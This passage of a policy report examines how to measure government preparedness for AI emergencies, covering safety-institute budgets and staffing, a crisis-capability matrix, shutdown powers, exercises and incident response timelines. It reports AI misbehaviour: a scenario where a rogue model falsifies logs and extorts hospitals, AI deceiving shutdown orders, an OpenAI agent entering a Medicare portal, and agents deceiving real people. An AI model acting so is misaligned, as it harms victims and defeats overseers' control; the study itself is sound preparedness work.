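The centre's capacity to test models can remain after it stops publishing evidence of that capacity. At the end of June, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two sources who said it was still testing models, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes its role in the administration's system for testing models before deployment. The centre's earlier publications still count in the World Internet Conference's checklist, which covers the period from January 2024. If a later edition covers only the period after the centre's last publication, the answer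 to whether a national institution has published safety research could change from yes to no even if the testing has not changed.

A body's influence is harder to assess with a checklist. The US government blocked two Anthropic models in June. The centre appears to have tested at least one of them days earlier, but Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little effect on the decision. A body may also lack the access it needs to carry out its mandate. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that the US agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release, although the model marked a large advance in autonomous cyberattacks.

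A checklist can partly record a body's quality if it includes facts that are still easy to check. These could include whether the body has a permanent head, when it last published a test result, whether it can compel a company to provide a model, and how many of its technical posts are filled. These facts would distinguish the US centre from the EU's AI Office, which has gained the power to demand access to frontier models, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

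### Scaling budgets to the task

The World Internet Conference's checklist has one yes-or-no item on dedicated funding for AI governance and another on government funding for AI safety research. Neither includes the amount, so a country that spends $1 million gets the same answer as one that spends $100 million. The amount is more informative, but it needs a point of comparison.

DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, allocated £66 million to the AI Security Institute for 2025/26 and plans to provide £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had $10 million for fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. ABC News puts the US figure at about one-eighth of the British one.

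IFP calculates that if the United States devoted the same share of its total budget to its centre as Britain does, it would spend $850 million a year. This exaggerates the shortfall, because testing a model for dangerous capabilities costs roughly the same in any country. Budget shares are more useful for comparing spending on work that grows with the population, such as training hospital staff for a pandemic.

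The most useful comparison is between the money available and the cost of the work the government has assigned. IFP estimated this cost for the US centre as follows.

1. It listed the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary had given the centre, and grouped them into four areas.
2. It estimated the technical staff each area needed, after speaking to people at organisations that evaluate AI and comparing staffing levels elsewhere. Each person cost about $350,000 a year, which is a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 for benefits and other costs.
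3. The four areas came to about $52 million: $3.5 million for bringing experts into government, $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, $13.7 million for monitoring AI and running the tests, and $10.2 million for sharing results and working with industry and other countries.
4. Support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing brought the total to $84 million.

A smaller version would cost $26 million and could run basic tests, but it would leave out many secondary tasks. An evaluator can divide each funding figure by these two costs.

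| Funding for the US centre | Amount per year | Share of the $26 million version | Share of the $84 million version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | $10 million | 38% | 12% |
| The same, with part of a loan from another federal fund | $15 million | 58% | 18% |
| Bill before the House in July 2026 | $20 million | 77% | 24% |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | 104% | 32% |
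| Eventual need, according to the bill's sponsor | $100 million | 385% | 119% |

The president's request would therefore just cover the smaller version, but only about a third of the cost of the full list of tasks. These comparisons are far more informative than the fact that the request was almost three times the 2026 appropriation.

IFP wants Congress to give the centre more money, so its estimate deserves checking, but some of its assumptions may make the total too low. It sets computing at only 8% of staff and overhead costs, and it assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major updates. METR estimates that models' abilities are growing quickly, so some tests may become too easy much sooner. Sharing work with other agencies could reduce the cost, since their staff would help with some tests for biological or nuclear dangers. Another evaluator could vary these assumptions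 to see how much the percentages change.

### Counting the right staff

Headcounts need the same treatment, because most public bodies do several jobs. The news agency Agence Europe reported that the EU's AI Office had 140 staff before its enforcement powers began, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. Stan puts the office's evaluation unit at 36 people. Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These figures are compatible because they count different things, but a researcher who cited one without saying what it covered could make the office look four times as large or as small.

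Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose AI alone. The office's entire staff of 140 is 88% of that target, and the 40 people working on safety are 25%. The safety staff are the closer match to the task, although supervising general-purpose AI may include some work that the office doesn't class as safety.

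Funded posts can also stay empty. FedScoop reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told Congress that the specialists who test AI models can easily earn more in the private sector. The EU office has had trouble recruiting too. At least two of its staff moved to the UK institute in a single year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. An evaluator should record how many technical posts are filled and how many specialists left during the year.

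Britain's institute has grown to more than 100 technical staff and tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT's 2025/26 accounts. Its planned budget is flat at £60 million until 2029/30. As wages rise, that will pay for fewer people, while more capable models will probably take longer to test. The same amount could be enough in 2026 and too little in 2029, so an evaluator needs to re-estimate the cost of the task each year as well as update the budget figure.

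## Testing what a government could do in specific crises

An evaluator can judge whether a testing institute has enough money once somebody has defined the institute's tasks. Preparedness for emergencies is harder to judge, because nobody has listed the tasks for a crisis that no state has faced. In capability-based planning, planners produce such a list by describing a varied set of crises, asking what the government would have to do in each, and looking for abilities that many of the crises require.

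Officials who use a risk register start by ranking dangers, an approach that Mengesha and colleagues call "predict-then-act". It works poorly when forecasts differ as widely as they do for AI. Planners who disagree about whether a model is likely to escape its developer's control can still agree that stopping an escaped model would require finding the computers it was using.

### From defence planning to civil emergencies

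The method comes from defence planning, where Paul Davis of RAND described it in a 2002 study. A defence ministry that prepares for only one war may buy forces that are useless in any other, so planners look for abilities that would be useful in many possible wars. Financial supervisors and Dutch flood planners use related methods.

The US Department of Homeland Security applied the idea to civil emergencies in its Target Capabilities List of September 2007. Officials derived the list from 15 national planning scenarios, and the results were biased because 12 of these concerned terrorism. A capability that helped in every terrorist attack and nowhere else would have been useful in 80% of the scenarios, while one that helped only in all the other emergencies would have been useful in 20%, even if those emergencies were far more common. The number of scenarios of each type acts as a weight,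 even if nobody states how likely each type is.

The scenarios also became outdated. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a set from the mid-2000s still influenced the list long after the threats had changed.

### Building a matrix of crises and capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues adapted the method to AI in August 2026, in five steps.

1. Choose the kinds of crisis. They chose loss of control over an AI system, AI-enabled biological threats, AI-enabled cyberattacks, and power concentration, in which some person or group uses AI to gain excessive power.
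2. Vary the scenarios on declared axes. Each kind of crisis has three axes with two possible values, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations. For loss of control, the axes are whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has begun to improve itself. Where several scenarios fitted one combination, the researchers preferred the more severe. The library has 28 scenarios for 32 combinations, so at least four combinations are empty.
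3. List the capabilities. Each consists of a function and a target, such as "contain" and "compute", meaning that the government can cut off an AI system's computing power. There are 65 in all.
4. Rate every capability in every scenario on five criteria.
5. Apply a decision rule to choose which capabilities to build first.

The ratings are deliberately coarse.

| Criterion | Question | Possible answers |
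|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Could a competent government use it in time without specific preparation? | Yes or no |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome? | Negligible, partial or major |
| Side effects | How much damage would the action itself do? | Low, significant or severe |

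If a capability isn't applicable, raters leave the other answers blank. Otherwise they divide the scenario into a series of moments. They judge the capability's effectiveness at the earliest moment when a well-meaning government could act. They judge whether the government could improvise it at the last moment before further delay would make the outcome worse. A "no" on improvisation therefore means that the government couldn't improvise the capability even if it used all the time available before that point.

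Raters also assume that the earlier steps a capability relies on are missing and that the steps after it will work. This helps them judge each capability on its own, but it means no rating measures how well a whole response would work.

### Decision rules

A government may want capabilities that help in many crises, or it may care most about the worst crises. Under each rule below, a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it meets the rule's condition.

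| Rule | Condition |
|---|---|
| No regret | At least partly effective, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | A major effect, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | At least partly effective, at a cost of only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | At least partly effective, with no substitute |
| Worst case | The same as load-bearing, in a scenario that threatens human existence |

Suppose that shutting down a country's internet would stop a rogue AI system but cause deaths in hospitals. The shutdown's severe side effects would rule it out under the first three rules, but it would still count as load-bearing if nothing else would work. Averaging its effectiveness and side effects into one number would hide this conflict, which the government would have to settle before a crisis to be ready to act in one.

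### What the pilot found

The full matrix pairs 65 capabilities with 28 scenarios, making 1,820 pairs, and the 13 capabilities in the pilot account for 364 of them. The researchers judged that 12 of the 13 would generally need advance preparation.

Coordination seems to help in almost every crisis but rarely ends one. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came at or near the top under most rules. The exception was "decisive only", where mobilising institutions scored 0.04 (about one scenario in 28), compared with 0.32 (about nine in 28) for containing an AI system where it is deployed.

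Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could start on coordination before deciding which rule to follow. That seems sensible, since naming a lead agency takes few resources. But the agreement between the five rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all require at least partial effectiveness, so their rankings would overlap somewhat whatever the ratings were.

Ratings also reflect what the raters already believed. No government has ever had to contain an escaped AI model, so ratings of how well one could do it are informed guesses, made here by the research team itself. A rater who thinks advanced AI would be almost unstoppable will rate containment as ineffective, while one who expects it to depend on a few large data centres will rate containment as decisive. A larger panel of raters would show how much these beliefs affect the results.

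The choice of scenarios still matters, although the axes make its effect easier to see. Without weights, every scenario counts equally, including ones that most experts might consider far-fetched. The researchers compared their library with the five futures in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, and every scenario fitted at least two of them. But the library fitted "Take-Off", the future with the fastest AI progress, much better than "Slow Burn", in which most of the scenarios could not happen. A government that expected slow progress might reasonably want a different library.

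In a scenario called "Winning the AGI Race", the raters found no indispensable capability. This may reflect the method more than it reflects governments. The raters may not have rated the right capabilities yet, or an emergency response may be the wrong remedy when a country gains power by building AGI first.

### Why the weakest capability matters more than the average

In some loss-of-control scenarios, the raters judged 12 of the 13 capabilities to be both useful and irreplaceable. In most biological scenarios, few capabilities met both criteria. Rating the other 52 capabilities could raise these counts but not lower them, unless researchers revise the first ratings.

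Suppose a response needs 12 capabilities, each with a 90% chance of working when the government calls on it. If their failures are independent, the chance that all of them work is 0.9¹² = 28%. A response that needed only two equally reliable capabilities would succeed 81% of the time.

An average hides this. The table compares two imaginary governments that both need all 12 capabilities.

| Government | Average chance per capability | Weakest capability | Chance that all 12 work |
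|---|---|---|---|
| A: eleven at 95%, one at 10% | 88% | 10% | 6% |
| B: all twelve at 80% | 80% | 80% | 7% |
| A, after raising its weakest to 80% | 94% | 80% | 46% |

Government A starts with a higher average across its capabilities than Government B, but its response is slightly less likely to succeed. Repairing A's one weak capability would raise its chance of success from 6% to 46%, while perfecting one of its strong ones would hardly change it. A response can't be more likely to succeed than any capability it depends on. Evaluators still need to look beyond the weakest capability, because B has no very weak one and still usually fails.

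Failures are unlikely to be independent. If one well-run agency provides several capabilities, they will tend to succeed together, and the chance that all of them work will lie between the product of their individual chances and the lowest of those chances.

The argument also depends on the raters being right that there are no substitutes. If half of the 12 capabilities were replaceable, the response in which each has a 90% chance of working would succeed 53% of the time instead of 28%. Where a government has several independent ways to do the same job, it needs only one of them to work, so its chance of success depends more on its best option than on its worst.

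### A model on rented computers

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University study by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), contains a detailed scenario for working through these questions. In the scenario, a company licenses an advanced model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in leased data centre space. Over several weeks the system breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and begins to extract payments from them. The original developer has no control over the adapted version or the computers that run it.

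The government first has to notice the problem. The system sends its owner false activity logs, so the company's own monitoring shows nothing wrong. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) reports that detection currently relies on tests before release and monitoring by developers, with little independent checking. Neither would necessarily reveal what a customer's adapted version was doing. A government would therefore need another source of information, such as reports from victims, and staff who could connect those reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes monitoring seven warning signs, including deception and the manipulation of human operators, but this works only if someone is in a position to see them.

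Officials responding to a cyberattack must work out who is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, in which participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system. A government that mistook the source might retaliate against another country while the AI system kept running.

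Next, somebody has to take charge. Britain assigns each risk to a lead department, but an escaped AI model could concern the departments responsible for technology, cyber security and energy at once. In February 2026, a parliamentarian asked what mechanisms the government had to coordinate departments' preparations for a loss of control over AI. Narayan, the AI minister, described research at the AI Security Institute and up to £27 million for work on alignment, but named no coordinating body.

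A House of Lords Library briefing from around the same time does describe a Central AI Risk Function in the science department, which works with the institute to reduce the likelihood and impact of AI risks. Reducing risks differs from commanding an emergency response, so an evaluator would need to ask which of the function's officials, if any, could give orders to other departments during an emergency. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. This puts a senior politician in charge of the subject, but a committee that oversees policy may not run the first hours of a response.

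The lead body then needs a legal power that fits the case. The US order against two Anthropic models in June 2026 relied on export controls. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that Anthropic couldn't separate foreign nationals from other users, so it had to switch the models off for everyone. The episode shows that a government can use a law written for another purpose to act quickly against a company that controls its own models. In the Brown scenario, the same order to the developer would achieve nothing, because the developer doesn't control the adapted system or the computers it runs on.

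Using a borrowed power has drawbacks even when it works. *The Debate Over xAI's Expansion in Memphis, Two Years In* notes that Alex Stamos, a security executive whom Hendrix (2026) interviewed, objected that the government had no written standard, gave no warning and offered the company no procedure for getting its models back. An evaluator should record whether a power has such a procedure, since officials may hesitate to use a power that a court could overturn.

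Britain's position looks weaker. Lord Clement-Jones, who proposed an emergency shutdown power in September 2026, said the government lacked a clear statutory power to order a shutdown. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that the government rejected the proposal, arguing that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. That objection is fair for a model running abroad, but ministers would still need a way to stop one in a British data centre if its operator refused to help.

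Finally, someone has to carry out the order. Colgan and colleagues rank the options, with the least precise and most costly at the bottom of this table.

| Action | Who must act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the activity | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides what it is doing |
| Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its passwords | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
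| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on computers outside the developer's control |
| Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or nobody can reach them, and a court order takes time |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | Network providers, internet exchanges | They miss one connection, or the law is untested |
| Cut off the electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the computers running |

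Researchers conclude that neither federal nor state authorities in the US could quickly and lawfully stop an AI system by cutting its power if they had to do so tomorrow. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The researchers also criticise current proposals because these specify who should decide to stop a system but not how anyone would do it.

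The amendment that Alex Sobel proposed in the British Parliament is a partial exception. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that the amendment would make data centre operators install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. It would also require ministers to give operators as much notice as possible of a shutdown order, so that they could challenge it in the High Court. This would protect businesses from a mistaken order, but it could delay the shutdown of an AI system that was still spreading.

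Several of the actions on the ladder can substitute for one another. If three of them each had an independent 50% chance of stopping the system, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one worked. But an AI system that was resisting could make them fail together by deceiving the people who give the orders or taking over the computers that transmit them. Detection has no substitute, because nobody can order a data centre to disconnect a system without knowing where the system is running.

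Shutting down the machines may not end the emergency. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containment, which halts the incident, from eliminating the threat. If dormant copies of the AI remain on other devices, restoring power and networks could restart the incident. A government therefore also needs people who can determine when it is safe to restore them, and hospitals and utilities that can manage until then.

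### National assessments and plans

RAND researchers led by Benjamin Boudreaux published an outline for loss-of-control response planning in October 2025. They argue that such planning is urgent. According to Gruetzemacher, the outline focuses on the institutions and governance arrangements that a response would need first. Mengesha and colleagues consider it detailed on loss of control but note that it doesn't cover other AI emergencies. This makes it less useful for choosing between investments, but an evaluator interested in one danger may learn more from a detailed plan for it than from a coarse matrix of 28.

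Someone also has to decide when to activate a plan. Somani and colleagues, whose work the UK government commissioned, found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. The matrix indicates what a state should be able to do, but not what evidence should prompt ministers to act.

Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs, recommends drafting agreements before a crisis so that leaders don't have to negotiate from scratch during one. Its example is an international amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, which officials had fully drafted years before political conditions allowed governments to adopt it. Governments could also prepare a draft shutdown order or an agreement on sharing evidence about an escaped model, and an evaluator could ask to see these drafts.

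For Britain's National Capabilities Assessment in 2026, officials held sessions on all 23 of the government's response capabilities and compared the capabilities with reasonable worst-case scenarios. For the first time, a dedicated team also red-teamed the assessment by looking for weaknesses in its judgements. The Cabinet Office reports that the government is addressing the "systemic findings", but it hasn't published them. Outsiders can therefore credit Britain for doing the assessment, but they can't tell how well it performed.

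A parallel set of reviews covers local emergency planning. The Cabinet Office's list of subjects for these reviews includes cyber incidents, telecommunications, flooding and animal disease, but not AI. Some of the reviews would still help in the Brown scenario, because the hospitals that the system broke into would need the same support as after any other cyberattack.

The British assessment examines which capabilities a particular state has, mostly for emergencies that don't originate in AI, while the AI matrix estimates which capabilities any competent government would need in AI emergencies. A high figure for necessary capabilities in the matrix therefore doesn't mean that a given country lacks them. An evaluator combining the two would look in one country for evidence of each capability marked as necessary in the matrix, such as a named duty officer, a legal opinion and a record of how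 long the last test took.

The answers could differ greatly between countries with the same laws. A government can send someone to the data centre if it is in the country, but if its companies rent their computing abroad, its power to order a shutdown might have very little effect unless it can persuade another state to act.

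## Measuring performance through exercises, response times and repairs completed

A government can have the right powers, staff and equipment and still use them badly. Evaluators can check how well it uses them by watching officials in exercises, timing their response to real incidents, and counting the known weaknesses they repair before a deadline. This evidence is closer to results than a statute or a budget is, but response times depend on when timing starts, and repair counts depend on which weaknesses are included.

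### How to score an exercise

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes a crisis to the people who would manage it, and they explain what they would do at each stage. In a live exercise, they carry out the response, usually on copies of real systems. Tabletops are cheaper but can make a team look better prepared than it is, because an official can say "we would call the data centre" even if nobody has the number.

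In *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Hurley reports that companies in the field advise deciding before the exercise what would count as success, and measuring things like response time and whether each problem reached the right person. US emergency managers often use a four-point scale from the federal Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program. An observer records whether the team performed each critical task without challenges, with some challenges, with major challenges, or not at all.

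Suppose the task is to order a data centre to disconnect an AI system within two hours. The observer would record when staff noticed the problem, when they reached the minister, when a lawyer confirmed the legal power to issue the order, and when the operator received it. If the order took five hours because three agencies each thought another was in charge, the rating would be "major challenges" at best, and the recorded times would show what to fix, which the rating alone would not.

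Live exercises can produce scores almost automatically. In Cyber Coalition 2026, a seven-day NATO exercise that ended in early December, about 1,800 people from 29 member states and five partners defended digital versions of their own countries. A map showed a green dot where a team had kept its virtual energy grid running and a red dot where hackers had crippled it. According to The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026), one of Ireland's two teams went red for 10 or 15 minutes and the other stayed green.

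Those are useful measurements of two teams, but the map is a poor way to rank countries. Each country adapted the storylines to its own systems, so the attacks were not equally hard. Ireland chose to defend its energy sector because the electricity company ESB had sent 18 people, its largest team yet. A good result there doesn't show how a sector with fewer experts would have done, and it shows little about AI, which The Irish Times found oddly peripheral to the exercise.

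### Government exercises with AI scenarios

The US Army has held two tabletop exercises on AI. The first, in September 2025, brought together about 15 company heads. The second, a half-day event at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026, included 14 senior cybersecurity executives from companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its scenario was a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an adversary used AI to attack Army networks continuously and faster than human defenders could respond.

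The exercise described in the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* was designed more to speed up the adoption of AI than to find out how well the Army would cope in an attack. The organisers asked participants to identify existing AI tools that would help defenders, and several of the companies in the room sell such tools. The Army planned to pilot promising tools within 30 to 90 days. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, took away 19 items for reflection and improvement, though he said that none was a specific product.

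In July 2026, members of two committees of the US House of Representatives played officials and advisers in a war game about a 2027 crisis over Taiwan. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, hosted it, according to SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack*. In the game, suspected Chinese hackers attacked ports, freight railways and airports, and members had to decide which networks to defend first and how closely to work with the companies that ran them. An AI agent trained on public documents about both countries' cyber strategies simulated the attacks, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security.

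The organisers asked reporters to leave so that members could speak candidly, so the public knows much more about the scenario than about how the players performed. The game may have improved legislators' awareness, which the organisers could have measured by asking the same factual questions before and after. But legislators would not run the response to a real attack, so their performance would be weak evidence of the government's preparedness.

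RAND has published more about what happened in its own games. These were not government exercises, although former federal officials took part. Smith and colleagues ran seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026 in which China exploited American anger about AI and lost jobs, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. Players struggled to work out who was behind the campaign in time to respond usefully. They also expected state and local officials to face such a campaign first, without clear communication from federal agencies. These findings are players' impressions from short discussions, so they are more useful for finding problems than for measuring how serious each one is.

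### Why completed recommendations are better evidence

After an exercise, the organisers usually write an after-action report, which lists what went wrong and recommends changes. Apart from what the participants learned, the government is no better prepared until somebody makes those changes. An evaluator can therefore calculate

completion share = recommendations carried out by their deadline / all recommendations due by then

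A government that held four exercises and carried out 6 of the 40 resulting recommendations would have a completion rate of 15%, compared with 80% for one that held a single exercise and carried out 8 of 10. Counting only exercises would rank the first government higher, even though it had left 34 known problems unsolved.

Britain's Exercise Cygnus, a rehearsal for an influenza pandemic in October 2016, shows the difference between recording that an exercise took place and measuring how many of its recommendations were completed. It produced 22 recommendations, and by mid-2020, with COVID-19 already spreading, officials had completed only 8 of them (36%). Britain would have received credit on a checklist for holding a large pandemic exercise. The completion share would have shown that most of the problems found in the exercise remained, but not that the scenario used the wrong disease.

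The share of recommendations completed is easy to manipulate if the people who write the recommendations also have to carry them out, since they can choose easy ones. Vague wording also makes it easy to manipulate. Smith and colleagues recommend that the US government clarify authorities and strengthen coordination with allies, and almost any meeting could count as progress on either. A recommendation needs an owner, a deadline and a description of what will exist when the work is finished before it can be counted. Evaluators should also report the most serious recommendations separately, because otherwise a new contact list counts as much as a new emergency power.

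Repeating the failed task is a better check on a repair than asking the people responsible whether they have finished it. If a team took five hours to issue a shutdown order and a year later takes 90 minutes, with different staff on duty and no advance notice of the scenario, the repair probably worked.

Britain could publish such figures after a multi-day exercise in 2027, its largest for home defence in decades. Ministers and hundreds of officials will respond to hybrid threats, such as cyberattacks combined with disinformation and sabotage. The Straits Times' *Britain to test readiness for hybrid attack* (2026) reports that the scenario will stay secret, which should make the test fairer. The government could still publish how many recommendations result, and later how many it has completed, without describing them.

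### The 7-1-7 target for outbreaks

Real emergencies test a government without anyone having to invent a scenario. Public health officials time their response to outbreaks with the 7-1-7 target, which Tom Frieden, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and his colleagues proposed in 2021. It has three parts:

- 7 days from the start of the outbreak to its detection;
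- 1 day from detection to notifying the public health authority;
- 7 days from notification to completing the first response.

The first response is a fixed list of actions, including starting an investigation, getting laboratory confirmation, treating patients, informing the public and setting up coordination. Without the list, officials could declare the response complete whenever they liked.

Bochner and colleagues (2023) applied the target to 41 past public health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Eleven of the events (27%) met all three parts. Countries did best on notification, completing it within a day in roughly 70% of cases, and met the detection and response targets about half the time each. The separate intervals are more useful than the total because delays at different stages need different remedies. If detection is slow, clinic staff may need training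 to recognise unusual cases, and if the response is slow, officials may need emergency money they can spend without waiting for approval.

The target has two weaknesses. Outbreaks that nobody detects never enter the data, so a country with poor surveillance may be judged only on the obvious ones. Investigators also have to reconstruct when an outbreak began, and a skilled team that traces it to an earlier patient will make its country's detection look slower than a careless team would.

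### A timeline for AI incidents

AI incidents need an extra stage, because a developer may know about one for weeks before any authority does. In Australia in 2026, for example, an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally got into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers public health insurance. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

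Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the timeline from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The date Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that cites the Guardian. All dates are in Australian time.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the first access |
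|---|---|---|
| The agent gets into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff read the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the flaw and tells the national cyber agency | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 19 September | 92 |
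| The agency first contacts OpenAI for details | 22 September | 95 |

The widely reported 84-day delay, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, is counted from 18 June. The access took place before dawn on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, so the count seems to combine an American start date with an Australian end date. Evaluators should use a single time zone because a one-day difference, though minor here, would decide whether a country met a one-day notification target.

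Detection took up to 54 days, against the 7-1-7 target of 7, and notification took at least 29 days, against a target of 1. OpenAI was responsible for most of both delays. The government shares responsibility for the detection delay because its own monitoring had not revealed the intrusion in the 83 days before the email arrived, which reflects poorly on its ability to discover intrusions.

Whether Services Australia met the seven-day target for the first response depends on which actions are on the list. The agency was already strengthening the portal's security on 14 September, four days after the email. If the list also includes getting details from the developer, the agency missed the target, because it took twelve days to ask for them. A reasonable list for AI incidents would be to stop the system's access, preserve the records of what it did, question the developer, search other government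 systems for the same activity, fix the flaw, name an official in charge, and warn anyone else at risk.

Seven days would be far too long for some of these tasks. Outbreaks usually grow over days or weeks, but the agent did its work in the portal within about an hour. An evaluator might allow a week to find every affected system but only hours to stop an agent that is still active.

The same case shows that one part of a government can be aware of a risk while another is unprepared for it. By late May 2026, the Australian Government had warned its agencies that frontier AI would make known weaknesses and outdated systems more dangerous. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its models' intrusion into Hugging Face, according to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) published guidance about it three days later. The centre of government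 therefore knew about this kind of danger, but the agency that received the warning in September checked the relevant inbox once a day.

An earlier audit had found a related weakness. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reports that in June 2024 the Australian National Audit Office found Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only partly effective. The auditors were mainly worried about whether the agency could keep working after a major breach, which this incident didn't test. An evaluator could still ask how many of the auditors' recommendations the agency had completed by June 2026.

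The government's review of the incident shows why accepting recommendations is a weak substitute for completing them. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations. One asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Officials could complete this by considering such reporting and rejecting it. A better measure would be whether a reporting duty is in force by a certain date, and how soon after an incident the first reports arrive.

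The government didn't release the review's findings, and Services Australia helped carry it out. A more independent review was possible in principle, because in May Australia had set up a board to conduct no-fault reviews of significant cyber incidents (Department of Home Affairs, *Cyber Incident Review Board established*, 2026). People tend to be franker when a review cannot blame them, and their accounts would supply the times an evaluator needs.

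Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found an incident during its own testing. It disclosed in August 2026 that agents had taken deceptive actions aimed at real people and organisations. Narayan, the AI minister, told The Indian Express that the institute had caught this and "stopped it quickly". The institute described some of the activity as sustained, so an evaluator would want to know how many minutes or hours passed before the institute stopped it.

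Even a very short time would mainly be evidence of how well the institute monitors its own tests, because its staff, unlike the officials in Australia, had started the agents and knew where they were running. Developers in the same position have been slower. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), a group of US House members, wrote that an OpenAI model had reportedly roamed the internet undetected for days, and that Anthropic had failed to detect attacks by its models for months.

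Two cases are too few to rank governments. Near misses may provide more data because they happen more often than serious incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that Narayan has announced plans for legislation that covers identifying and reporting both. A government that timed its handling of every near miss could learn within a year or two whether it was getting faster.

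### Counting repairs

Governments can also fix weaknesses before anything happens. To measure this, an evaluator lists every system exposed to a danger, sets a deadline, and counts how many have been repaired and tested by then.

Britain has published two such figures. Narayan said in October 2026 that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix identified weaknesses from 50 days to eight. In a series of internal events, officials also used frontier AI to find more than 400 software flaws in public sector systems, and patched them. The first figure is more informative, because 400 repairs could be nearly all of the serious flaws or a small fraction of them.

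An average repair time can mislead if it includes only completed repairs. Suppose staff find 100 flaws, fix 80 in an average of eight days, and leave the 20 hardest open for months. The average would still be eight days. The share of all flaws fixed within 30 days would be at most 80%, because the 20 open flaws would count as failures.

The US Congress measured federal agencies' preparations for the year 2000 computer problem against a fixed deadline. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. From 1996, a House subcommittee chaired by Representative Stephen Horn gave 24 agencies letter grades for their progress. The later grades relied largely on how soon each agency would finish repairing its most important systems at its current pace. For example, an agency that had 120 systems left and was repairing 10 a month would need another year, even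 if it had planned to finish sooner.

About 92% of the US government's "mission-critical" computer systems were ready for the year 2000 by its own deadline of 31 March 1999. But agencies decided which systems were mission-critical, and the total fell from about 8,600 in late 1997 to about 6,400 in early 1999. Some of the reduction was legitimate, because agencies retired old systems or corrected their lists. Even so, removing systems can raise the percentage considerably, since 5,900 repaired systems are 92% of 6,400 but only 69% of 8,600. An evaluator should keep the first list and require a reason for each system removed from it.

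Few serious failures occurred on 1 January 2000, which could mean that the Y2K repairs had worked or that the problem had been smaller than people feared.

### Encryption that quantum computers could break

The current equivalent is replacing encryption that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. Much of the internet relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a practical amount of time but that quantum computers could. Post-quantum cryptography uses different problems. Unlike the year 2000 problem, this one has no known date, and some of the harm can begin earlier because an adversary can copy encrypted messages now and read them once a suitable machine exists.

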